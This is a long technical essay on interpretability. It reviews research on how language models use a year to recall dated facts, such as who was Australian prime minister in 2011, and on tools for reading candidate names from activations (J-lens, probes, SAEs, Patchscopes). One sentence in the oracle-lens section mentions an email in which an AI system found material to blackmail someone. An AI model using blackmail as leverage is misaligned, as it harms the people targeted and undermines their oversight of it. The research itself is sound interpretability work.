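Answering all four questions correctly would require both terms on the left to be positive and both terms on the right to be negative, which is impossible. Some part of the model must therefore respond to the combination of office and year. An MLP unit can do this, just as a unit can respond to "Jordan" only when it follows "Michael".

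### Two routes from the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced the year through four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts put the year first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They used only facts from 2010 to 2020 whose answer changed over time and for which the model correctly gave at least two different answers.

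The researchers blocked one part of the prompt at a time from attending to the year, over nine neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced the probability of the right answer mainly when the block was in the early to middle layers, while blocking the last token reduced it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the words for the relation had much less effect. The year therefore affects the answer both through the subject's vector and directly at the last token.

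To test how the year affects the subject's vector, researchers ran each prompt with two different years and copied the vector at the subject's last token from one run into the other. This raised the score of the answer for the year the vector came from, lowered the score of the answer for the original year, and hardly changed the scores of answers for other years. In the Ronaldo example, copying the vector from a 2010 run into a 2020 run should favour Real Madrid over Juventus without raising the scores of his other clubs.

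The vector might have carried only a general signal for "2010" that is the same for every subject, leaving later layers to work out the club. The researchers tested this by averaging the difference between the two years over other subjects and adding that average to the original vector. They also blocked all later attention to the year. The real vector recovered 24 to 38 percent of the difference in scores between the two runs, depending on the model, while the vector built from the average recovered at most 10 percent. Most of the year's effect at the subject is therefore specific to that subject, as expected if the model has already started to select an answer there.

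On the direct route, the selection happens later. The researchers took the information that attention carries from the year to the last token in one run and added it to the other. This recovered 37 to 49 percent of the difference in scores when the MLPs at the last token could change in response, but 1 percent or less when the researchers held those MLPs at their original outputs. Attention thus brings the year to the last token in a form that does not yet favour any answer, and the MLPs there turn it into a preference for one. A joint feature for office and year, like the one in the scoring example, would be in these MLPs.

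The effects of the two routes roughly add up, and together they account for 69 to 90 percent of the year's total effect. The route through the subject accounts for 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for questions about a position held, but only 20 to 46 percent for questions about a sports team.

The first of these figures may not apply to prime ministers, because the questions about positions start from a person and ask for the post, the reverse of the Australian question. The Australian prompt with the year first also puts "prime minister of" before "Australia", so the model could combine the office with the year before it reaches the country. Niwa and colleagues used prompts in which the relation came after the subject, and they did not test prompts with the year last, where the route through "Australia" is unavailable.

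If the route through the subject is important, models might do worse with the year at the end. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, moved the year from the end to the front of 3,000 questions about news events. All six models improved, but only by 0.6 to 4.8 percent relative to their original scores. GPT-4 went from 43.1 to 44.4. These gains may understate the effect on questions like the Australian one, because many of the news questions did not need a year. When the researchers deleted it, the models still correctly answered more than half of the questions they had previously got right.

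### Attention heads that carry the year

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-2-7b-chat, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini for attention heads that specialize in dated facts. For each fact, they estimated how much removing each connection between the model's components would lower the log-probability of the right answer, and kept the connections that mattered most. Some facts were dated, such as who was president of South Korea in 1999, 2004 or 2009, and others were undated, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit.

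A few heads appeared in almost all the networks for dated facts and in none of those for undated facts. The researchers call them temporal heads. Llama 2 had two, in layers 15 and 18, and the other models had one each. These heads attend strongly to the year and the subject. They also appeared, though less strongly, when the prompt replaced the year with a description such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they respond to descriptions of a year as well as to digits.

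The researchers then disabled these heads and measured the probability of the right answer relative to the other candidates:

| Model | Dated facts | Presidents only | Undated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 80.7% → 75.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 57.2% → 49.4% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 72.1% → 69.6% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Disabling the heads reduced performance on dated facts but barely affected undated ones. Scores on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, fell by no more than 0.6 points. But Phi-3-mini's large drop came almost entirely from questions about countries' defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7 to 11.5 percent. Across its other six categories, the probability fell by an average of 0.7 points.

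Presidents are the closest category to prime ministers. Disabling these heads lowered the probability of the right president by 2.5 to 7.8 points, leaving it at about half in Qwen and more than two thirds in the other models. The heads help with dated facts, but other components must also carry the year, so I would not expect disabling them to change the answer from Gillard to Rudd very often.

Park and colleagues also tried to change an answer by strengthening the time signal. They took prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly for 2009, such as one about the president of South Korea, and recorded the vector that a temporal head makes available from the year's position. They averaged these vectors, multiplied the average by 1, 3 or 6, and added it at the year's position in a prompt that the model had answered incorrectly. For the president of Russia in 2009, the answer changed from "Vladimir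 Putin" to the correct "Dmitry Medvedev".

When tried with every head in Llama 2, the edit succeeded most often with the temporal head in layer 18. It also worked in Qwen 1.5 but had little effect in Phi-3-mini.

This is good evidence that the signal for a year can affect which name a model gives, even when the signal comes from prompts about another country. It need not conflict with the finding that a general year signal recovers little at the subject's position, because Park and colleagues added their signal at the year itself, where later positions could read it and combine it with Russia. They also multiplied it by up to 6.

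The edit strengthened a date already in the prompt, so it did not test whether a different date would produce a different name. Inserting the head's signal for 2005 and checking whether "Putin" returned could test this. In the Australian case, inserting the signal for 2008 into the 2011 prompt should specifically favour "Kevin". If the edit only lowered the score of "Julia", or raised "Tony" as much as "Kevin", it would have disrupted the recall without changing the year.

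### How models represent dates

To match a year with a prime minister, a model needs some representation of when things happened. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for one in the Llama 2 models, using the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and newspaper headlines. They fitted linear formulas, called probes, to predict the relevant date from the model's activations at the end of each name, title or headline. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 84 percent of the variation in when the historical figures died, 89 percent for release dates and 75 percent for headlines, on examples not used to fit them. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

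A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Gurnee and Tegmark also held a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values while the model completed prompts ending in "was written in 19". This changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

A model might compare the year in the prompt with the period it associates with each prime minister. A single date per person would not work for Rudd, because the midpoint between the start of his first term and the end of his second is October 2010, when Gillard was in office.

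The year in the prompt has its own representation, which changes through the layers. *The Other Mind*, a study of ten models, found that earlier layers represent years mainly as numbers, while later layers develop a representation based on distance from a reference time. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested the causal role of a year representation in OLMo2-7B in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They used prompts such as "In 1960 there", which the model continues with a verb in either the past tense or the present or future tense. They searched for a single direction in the activations that controlled this choice. When they replaced the component along that direction with the component from a prompt with a different year, the tense changed to match the new year.

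The direction worked at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. This position makes sense because OLMo2 splits years into two tokens, such as "201" and "1" for "2011", so the full year is not available until the second token. In the early layers, the replacement also worked with four-digit numbers that were not years.

This experiment can't show how a model tells 2008, when Rudd was prime minister, from 2011, when Gillard was. Both years take the verb "was", so a direction that only separates the past from the present and future would pass the test, even though it isn't enough to choose between the two names.

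### Errors on dated facts

Models sometimes give the same name for different years. Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral-7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but it gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. The researchers suggest that the model may favour popular names, but one example does not establish this. Researchers could test the idea on Australia by asking a model about every year since 1996 and counting the wrong names it gives. Errors caused by frequency in the training text should cluster on the most frequently mentioned prime minister, while errors caused by recency should cluster on whoever held the office near the end of the training data.

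However, recent facts are not always easier. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models scored lower on French trivia questions about the 2000s to the 2020s than on historical ones. The recent questions included more popular culture and news, which models found difficult, so the date may not be the cause.

Questions that omit the year are a separate problem because the model has to assume a current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change that year with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Over 351 target years, the model named the target as the current year 94.6 percent of the time, but the year at which it switched from past to present or future tense moved to the target only 1.7 percent of the time. Telling a model that the year is 2011 and then asking who is prime minister may therefore involve a different mechanism from asking who was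 prime minister in 2011.

Models can also do well on a benchmark without relying much on the exact year. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in older models, replacing the year in a question with a random one reduced performance by 40 to 53 percent. A year that was wrong by three reduced it by only 3 percent when the question used a relative expression ("five years ago") and by 10 percent when it stated the year as a number. This tolerance helps when a question describes a specific event and gets the year slightly wrong. It would be a serious fault for the Australian question, because a three-year shift from 2011 changes the answer to Rudd (2008) or Abbott (2014).

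*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of dates more strictly. It used 2,003 facts with a start and an end date, and compared the probabilities each model gave the same answer when the date in the question changed. For example, a model should give "Barack Obama" a higher probability as US president in 2011 than in 1998. The best five of 18 models gave the answer a higher probability with the correct date in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. Even the most consistent model got every comparison right for only 6 percent of facts.

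That 6 percent is less bad than it sounds, because each fact had on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, and a single mistake was enough to fail. The comparisons kept the name fixed and varied the date, whereas the Australian question fixes the date and has several candidate names. A model could give "Gillard" a higher probability in 2011 than in 2005 and still prefer "Rudd" in 2011. The dataset excluded facts that were true in two separate periods, so it could not include Rudd's time as prime minister, which is the harder case.

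A model that correctly names who held an office in a given year can still get the dates wrong when given the person's name. Wallat and colleagues reversed such questions, turning "Who was the American president in 2012?" into a question about when Obama was president. Of the facts that models got right in the original direction, they got between 47 and 68 percent wrong in the reverse one.

### A year with three right answers

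The 2013 prompt poses a different difficulty because it has three right answers. Gillard held office for 177 days of that year, Rudd for 83 and Abbott for 105. A model that divided its probability in proportion to their time in office would give them about 48, 23 and 29 percent. It would look uncertain even though it represented the year well.

The real probabilities probably depend on what people wrote about the year. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that models gave answers a much higher probability in the years when a fact started or stopped being true than in years when it was false. They suggest that texts mention these years more often because of events such as elections. Each of the three prime ministers took or left office in 2013, so this effect could raise the probability of all three names.

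Changes of office also made the models in the temporal-heads study less reliable. When Park and colleagues disabled the heads, the probability that the models assigned to wrong South Korean presidents rose sharply around the changes of 2002–2003 and 2007–2008. Niwa and colleagues excluded years with more than one right answer, so we can learn little from their two routes about how a model chooses a name for 2013.

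When two correct names have similar scores, an intervention with a weak effect can look strong. If "Julia" scores 12.1 and "Tony" 12.0, adding 0.2 to the score of "Tony" changes the answer. In 2011, with "Julia" several points ahead, the same intervention would leave the answer unchanged. An experimenter should therefore compare the changes in scores or use a date with only one right answer.

"August 2013" has only one correct answer, since Rudd was prime minister for the whole month. But the model then needs more precise dates for the changeovers, and Wallat and colleagues found that models were 27 to 75 percent less accurate at giving the exact day of an event than at giving only the year. A wrong answer for August 2013 could mean that the model failed to use the month or that it never learned when Rudd returned.

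## Reading candidate names from the middle layers

Halfway through the layers, the vector at "was" in "The prime minister of Australia in 2011 was" is a list of numbers. Researchers have several ways to translate such a vector into words, which can show what names the model has retrieved before it outputs one.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used on "Iron Man", treats a middle layer as if it were the last one:

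$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

*U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, points out that applying the output matrix directly to a middle-layer vector, as the logit lens does, means assuming that the remaining layers leave the vector unchanged. That is roughly true near the end of the network but not earlier, because later layers can move a concept from one direction to another. Suppose that vectors have only two entries, that a middle layer represents Gillard as (1, 0), and that later layers turn this into (0, 1). If the output matrix maps (0, 1) to "Gillard" and (1, 0) to "general", the logit lens shows "general" at the middle layer even though the model has already retrieved Gillard.

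The tuned lens tries to correct for this by training. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible over many texts:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

A tuned lens is good at predicting the next token, but its prediction can be a poor description of the current layer. The prompt "The party of the prime minister of Australia in 2011 was" leads to "Labor", with Gillard as an unstated intermediate step. A tuned lens could show "Labor" in an early layer, before the model has identified Gillard, because the words "party" and "Australia" make it a likely answer.

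The researchers who wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* observed this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared both lenses with their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, on a prompt for which the model had to identify Mars in order to answer "red". They numbered layers by percentage of depth:

| Method | Readout below layer 58 | Readout in higher layers |
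|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red", from layer 38 | "red" |
| J-lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

In the first third of the layers, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about what the model has computed on any particular prompt.

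### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the J-lens in July 2026. Like the linear maps for single relations, it relies on averaged Jacobians, but these cover general text instead of one relation. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of each Jacobian gives the change in the $i$th number of the final vector for each small increase in the $j$th number of the middle-layer vector. The lens uses an average of many such matrices:

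$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the middle-layer vector and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to the text that models train on. Researchers compute $J_\ell$ once for each layer of a model and can then apply it to any prompt:

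$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In the two-entry example, the Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the J-lens correctly shows "Gillard".

Each token has its own direction under the lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma^\top u_w$$

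where $u_w$ is the token's row in the output matrix and $\Gamma$ holds the fixed scaling factors of the final normalization. The inner product of $d_\ell(w)$ with the activation determines where the token ranks. A researcher interested only in Gillard, Rudd and Abbott therefore needs just three inner products at each layer, provided that each name is a single token.

The average includes later positions because a concept often affects text some way after it. In the 2011 prompt, the token after "Australia" is "in", but a prime minister's name may follow soon. An outside reviewer concluded from the paper's comparisons that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from these later positions. Gurnee and colleagues say the versions they tried performed fairly similarly.

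Averaging over many prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. On the question about the governing party, slightly strengthening the Gillard direction raises the score of "Labor". Few other prompts require naming her party, so this effect nearly disappears from the average, while the direction's tendency to raise the score of her own name remains.

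The method needs fewer than a thousand prompts. When Gurnee and colleagues varied the number, the J-lens outperformed both other lenses with as few as 10, and more prompts brought modest improvements. One reason may be that a single 128-token passage contains 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$.

### Why regression skips ahead to the answer

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, but only the tuned lens skips ahead. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let $g$ measure how active the Gillard feature is in a middle layer, and suppose it is 1 in one context out of every thousand and 0 in all others. Later layers add $g$ to the score of "Gillard", and a unit in those layers that looks up her party adds $\max(0, g - 0.5)$ to the score of "Labor".

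| Estimated effect of $g$ | On "Gillard" | On "Labor" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average derivative | 1 | 0.001 |

Regression compares contexts where $g$ is 1 with contexts where it is 0, and the score of "Labor" differs by 0.5 between them. A regression lens therefore shows "Labor" as soon as Gillard is active, although the model has yet to look up her party. The J-lens uses the derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny increase in $g$. Where $g$ is 0, a tiny increase leaves the party unit switched off and has no effect on "Labor", so only the one context in a thousand where $g$ is 1 contributes. The J-lens therefore shows almost only "Gillard".

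This advantage depends on how activations are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and derives how far the two differ when activations are not Gaussian. If $g$ were Gaussian, the regression slope and the average derivative would be equal by Stein's lemma. The two differ in the example because $g$ is almost always 0 and occasionally 1, which is how researchers generally expect a feature for one person to behave.

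Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and larger for arithmetic, rhyming and questions in other languages. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, and the tuned lens was the best.

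Gillard is the answer to the plain 2011 question, so there is no intermediate person for a tuned lens to miss. But the lens could still show "Julia" at the word "was" before the model has used the year, because she is a likely answer for Australia. The J-lens is therefore the better choice for finding the layer at which the model uses the year to select her.

### J-space and the list of candidates

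The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score. To obtain a shorter list of active concepts, researchers approximate the activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, one per token, with no negative amounts:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 terms, because about that many J-lens vectors are active at a typical position. Without a limit, these sums could produce almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens, and so more J-lens vectors, than the activation has dimensions.

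The part of an activation that lies in J-space accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variance. The list therefore leaves out most of what the model represents at "was", and some of that could matter for recall. For example, the model could represent the year in a form that doesn't correspond to any token.

The readings are also useful only in some layers. In Sonnet 4.5, they show meaningful concepts from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones show the next token. *U-Space* always reads at two-thirds of the depth, such as layer 42 of a 64-layer model.

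An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the order of names in the list is informative. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the J-lens ranked it highly. Across 14 categories, the lens's ranking of ten possible answers usually correlated strongly with the model's output scores, especially in later layers. The scores of "Julia", "Kevin" and "Tony" should therefore give a reasonable idea of how close the alternatives are.

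However, a name can appear in the readout without being a serious candidate. In another experiment, the model read lists of words from one category. After just the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Within a few words, it included nearly all of an 80-word list, including words the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category through its members. If Gillard, Rudd, Abbott and Howard all appear at "was", the model may likewise be representing "Australian prime ministers" as a group, without having used the year to compare them.

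### Replications in other models

An independent team with an advance copy of the paper rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They used 25 passages of 128 tokens and left out the first four tokens of each, whose activations were unusually large. They reproduced several of the main findings and reported that a coding agent could do most of this work from the paper alone. They also built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four passages, in about an hour on eight GPUs. That lens worked reasonably well, though they checked it less carefully.

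By 10 July 2026, Neuronpedia offered the lens for 12 open models. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe asking a Qwen model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The top entry in the readout was "spiders", a word that isn't in the question.

The lens did badly in an informal test on two much older models. A self-described beginner compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, using 60 prompts and measuring how highly each lens ranked the token the model would output next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In early layers it typically ranked that token in the thousands, whereas the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. On GPT-2 medium, the tester reported that the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the reported ranks there were nearly equal, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

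This result is weaker evidence about reading candidate names than it may seem. The main measure was next-token prediction, on which Gurnee and colleagues' own lens also scored worst, and the test did not measure whether the lens finds unstated intermediate concepts. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to dismiss because the method takes later tokens into account. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. The J-lens may work poorly in very small models, so a failure to find Gillard in GPT-2 would not show that larger models lack a readable representation of her.

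### Frequent tokens and ambiguous names

Common tokens can score well regardless of the prompt. In the GPT-2 test, both lenses added a fixed amount to each score that differed by token and had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the Jacobian, the J-lens appeared to outperform the other lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first in its results across all 60 prompts, and its top five were filler such as commas and spaces.

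"John" and "Tony" could likewise outrank "Julia" in a middle layer merely because they are common. Comparing two years avoids most of this problem. If $b_w$ is the constant for token $w$, then, leaving aside normalization, the difference between its scores is

$$s_w(2008) - s_w(2011) = d_\ell(w)\cdot\left(h_\ell^{2008} - h_\ell^{2011}\right)$$

The constant cancels out. Once the model has used the year, "Kevin" should have a positive difference and "Julia" a negative one. If the names appear only because the model represents Australian prime ministers as a group, both differences should be close to zero.

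Even a reliable reading of "Julia" does not identify Gillard, because the same token begins Julia Roberts's name and is also the name of a programming language. Similarly, "Tony" fits both Abbott and Blair. Surnames are more specific but often consist of several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the J-lens, like the logit lens and the tuned lens, is restricted to single tokens.

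The restriction could make the wrong names look like the model's top candidates. The GPT-2 small feature described earlier raises the scores of "Abbott", "Turnbull" and "Rudd", so each of these surnames is a single token in that model. If a tokenizer keeps those three whole but splits "Gillard", then when Gillard is the correct answer, the lens can list the other three surnames but not hers.

### Reading whole names

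Gurnee and colleagues address this problem with the template lens, a set of whole-word vectors for about 12,700 common words. On 126 multi-step prompts, the J-lens usually found the intermediate concept when it was a single token but did much worse as the number of tokens grew. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. For "photosynthesis", it ranked the whole word near the top, whereas the J-lens showed only "phot".

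The researcher has to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. That would be manageable for the seven Australian prime ministers since 1996. But some words appear near the top of the list for many unrelated texts, so the researcher still needs to check the readings against comparison prompts.

Another method, the oracle lens, doesn't need a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues first trained a model to convert any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. They then froze that model and trained a second one to propose phrases whose vectors add up to approximately the original activation. On an email in which an AI system had found material for blackmail, the J-lens showed the fragment "black", while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". The oracle lens could in principle produce "Julia Gillard" too, but it requires training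 two additional models.

### Probes

The probes described earlier predicted dates, but researchers can also train one to predict a name. For the Australian question, they could record the vector at "was" for many dated prompts, label each one with the right prime minister, and fit

$$P(\text{name} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The probe's labels can be whole names, so tokenization is not a problem. But the probe can output only the names it was trained on, and it may output the right one by detecting something other than the name. If every 2008 prompt is labeled Rudd and every 2011 prompt is labeled Gillard, a probe that detects only the year will label them all correctly.

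The prompt "The foreign minister of Australia in 2011 was" would expose this mistake. The answer is Rudd, but a probe that detects the year instead of the retrieved name would output Gillard. Gurnee and colleagues took a similar precaution when building probes for unstated concepts. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all concepts.

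### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a small number of directions:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot h + a_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $f_i$ measures how active a feature is, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes the error between $\hat h$ and $h$ plus a penalty on total activity, so that most features are zero on any given input. The largest SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had about 34 million features, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026).

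Those features have no names at first, so a second language model usually reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Researchers then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other passages. On the Australian prompt, the active SAE features might include one labelled "Julia Gillard" and another labelled "Australian politics". These labels are based on which texts activate a feature, not on how the feature affects the output.

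Ronge and colleagues tested open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and use them to influence the output, but they struggled to distinguish features with similar themes. This matters particularly for Gillard, Rudd and Abbott, who appear in many of the same articles. A "Gillard" label would be more convincing if the feature stayed inactive on texts about the other two.

SAEs also cover much more than the J-lens, including concepts with no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features align with J-space. Most of the others concern grammar and similar low-level information, so a researcher has to search through many irrelevant features to find the names.

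### Getting a model to describe an activation

Patchscopes uses the language model itself to interpret an activation. A researcher copies the activation from one prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt, then lets the model continue writing. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) used a second prompt that listed names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended in the placeholder "x". The model then described whatever the inserted activation represented.

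One experiment took the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from each layer of a 40-layer model and inserted it at the first layer of a second run, in which the model generated a description. Another model rated how closely each description matched Wikipedia's. Across the examples tested, the model usually identified the person, place or other subject within the first 20 layers. The same method applied at "was" in the prime minister prompt could produce a full name, however many tokens it has, or a description such as "Australian prime minister".

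Patchscopes can also extract a particular fact. For example, the researchers inserted a vector for Spain into a prompt about "the largest city in x" and checked whether the model produced "Madrid". In early layers, Patchscopes did better than trained probes on seven of eight tasks, but the probes did better on four of the tasks in some later layers. The researchers scored Patchscopes generously, counting it as correct if the right answer appeared in any of the first 20 outputs for any layer at which they inserted the vector.

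The model also keeps computing after the insertion, which makes the results harder to interpret. "Madrid" may have been in the vector already, or the model may have looked it up from "Spain" during the second run. Likewise, inserting the vector for Australia into "The prime minister of x in 2011 was" could produce "Julia Gillard" even if the vector represented only the country.

Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train models specifically to write such descriptions. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Another, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the activation:

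$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h$$

Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for making $\hat h$ similar to $h$. Anthropic's summary of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions were uninformative at first and improved as the reconstructions improved. Unlike a list of tokens, a description can express how concepts are related, for example that Gillard is prime minister and Rudd is foreign minister.

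Gurnee and colleagues warn that a verbalizer's descriptions can include claims with no basis in the activation, because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to those claims. They expect this to happen less with the oracle lens, which uses a fixed conversion from phrases to vectors, but it also reconstructs activations less accurately. For example, a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the language model may be able to recall who was prime minister of Australia in 2011, so it could output "Gillard" for an activation that represents only the country, the office and the year.

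The prompt with the year last can expose some of these errors, because the vector at "Australia" cannot depend on the year. The verbalizer could reasonably mention several prime ministers when describing that vector, but if it gave Gillard as the answer, it must have guessed.

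## A name that can be read, a name that is stated, and a name that drives the answer

Suppose the J-lens at "was" in the 2011 prompt lists Gillard and Rudd near the top, and the model outputs "Julia Gillard". An experimenter replaces the Rudd feature with an Abbott feature, and the output stays the same. The Rudd feature was present in the activation, but the answer did not depend on it. If replacing the Gillard feature does change the output, then the answer depended on that feature.

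A name is readable if a particular tool finds it in an activation, for example if the J-lens ranks it among the top ten tokens at some layer. The stated answer is the name the model outputs. A name drives the answer if editing its feature, while the rest of the computation runs as usual, changes the output.

Whether a name can be read, is stated, or drives the answer depends on the experimenter's choices. A probe may find a name that the J-lens misses, and rephrasing the question may change the stated answer. Whether a name counts as driving the answer depends on how the experimenter alters it. Removing the Gillard feature tests whether the model needs that feature, and might do nothing because another part of the activation also carries her name. Inserting a strong Rudd feature into the same activation tests whether that feature can change the answer, and it might do so even if the removal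 had no effect.

A model can also explain how it reached an answer, but the explanation is more output text and may not describe the computation that produced the name.

### Readable but unused

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a direct test of whether a readable concept drives the output. The researchers used eight short prose passages, each in a language that the text never names, and set the model four kinds of task. They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language, at every token of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

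| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |

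The last three rows are examples of flexible inference, the researchers' term for one of the four kinds of task. Across the eight passages, the J-lens showed the language's name at similar rates in all four kinds. The swap changed the answer on nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or infer something from it, but had little effect on the other two kinds of task.

The question about switching languages is the most informative. If the model detected the switch by comparing the French sentence with a label for the surrounding language, changing that label to French should have changed the answer to "No". The answer stayed "Yes", so the model must have detected the switch in some other way.

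The swap left the passage's tokens unchanged, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words. The experiment therefore shows that the readable label did not drive the continuation, but it does not identify what did.

A similar test could use a biography of Gillard that never names her. Swapping her vector for Abbott's might change the model's answer to "Who is this about?", but the model might still write "she" in the next sentence.

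A concept can also matter for one question but not another at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. For that sentence, they asked the model either to name the country or to name a country the sentence was not describing, and removed the J-lens vector for France in different layers. They ran the same test on 63 items that the model normally answered correctly under both instructions.

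Removing the vector between 75 and 92 percent of the way through the network made the model less likely to output the implied concept, whether it was told to name the concept or avoid it. Removing it between 38 and 54 percent of the way through barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to give the concept it was supposed to avoid. Removing the vector for a different concept of the same type had a much smaller effect. The earlier representation of France was evidently necessary for avoiding the word but not for producing it.

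A Gillard feature in the early-middle layers could therefore be irrelevant to answering "Who was prime minister in 2011?" but essential to answering "Name a prime minister who was not in office in 2011". An experimenter who tested only the first question would conclude that the feature had no function.

### Used but not readable

Text with lines of a fixed width provides the reverse case. To continue such text, a model has to break each line at about the right column, so it must keep some record of how many characters the line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven passages and asked it to continue each one, state the line width, or give the first letter of that number written as a word.

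In one passage, the J-lens showed no numbers while the model continued the text, although the model broke the line in roughly the right place. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions and the model answered "46". Numbers appeared at more positions when they asked for the first letter, and the model answered "F".

They then mapped every count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties. The stated width changed to "65" and the first letter to "S", but the line break did not move. We would expect this if the vectors were inactive during the continuation, because swapping two amounts close to zero changes almost nothing. The model kept track of the width in a form that the lens did not detect and the swap did not change.

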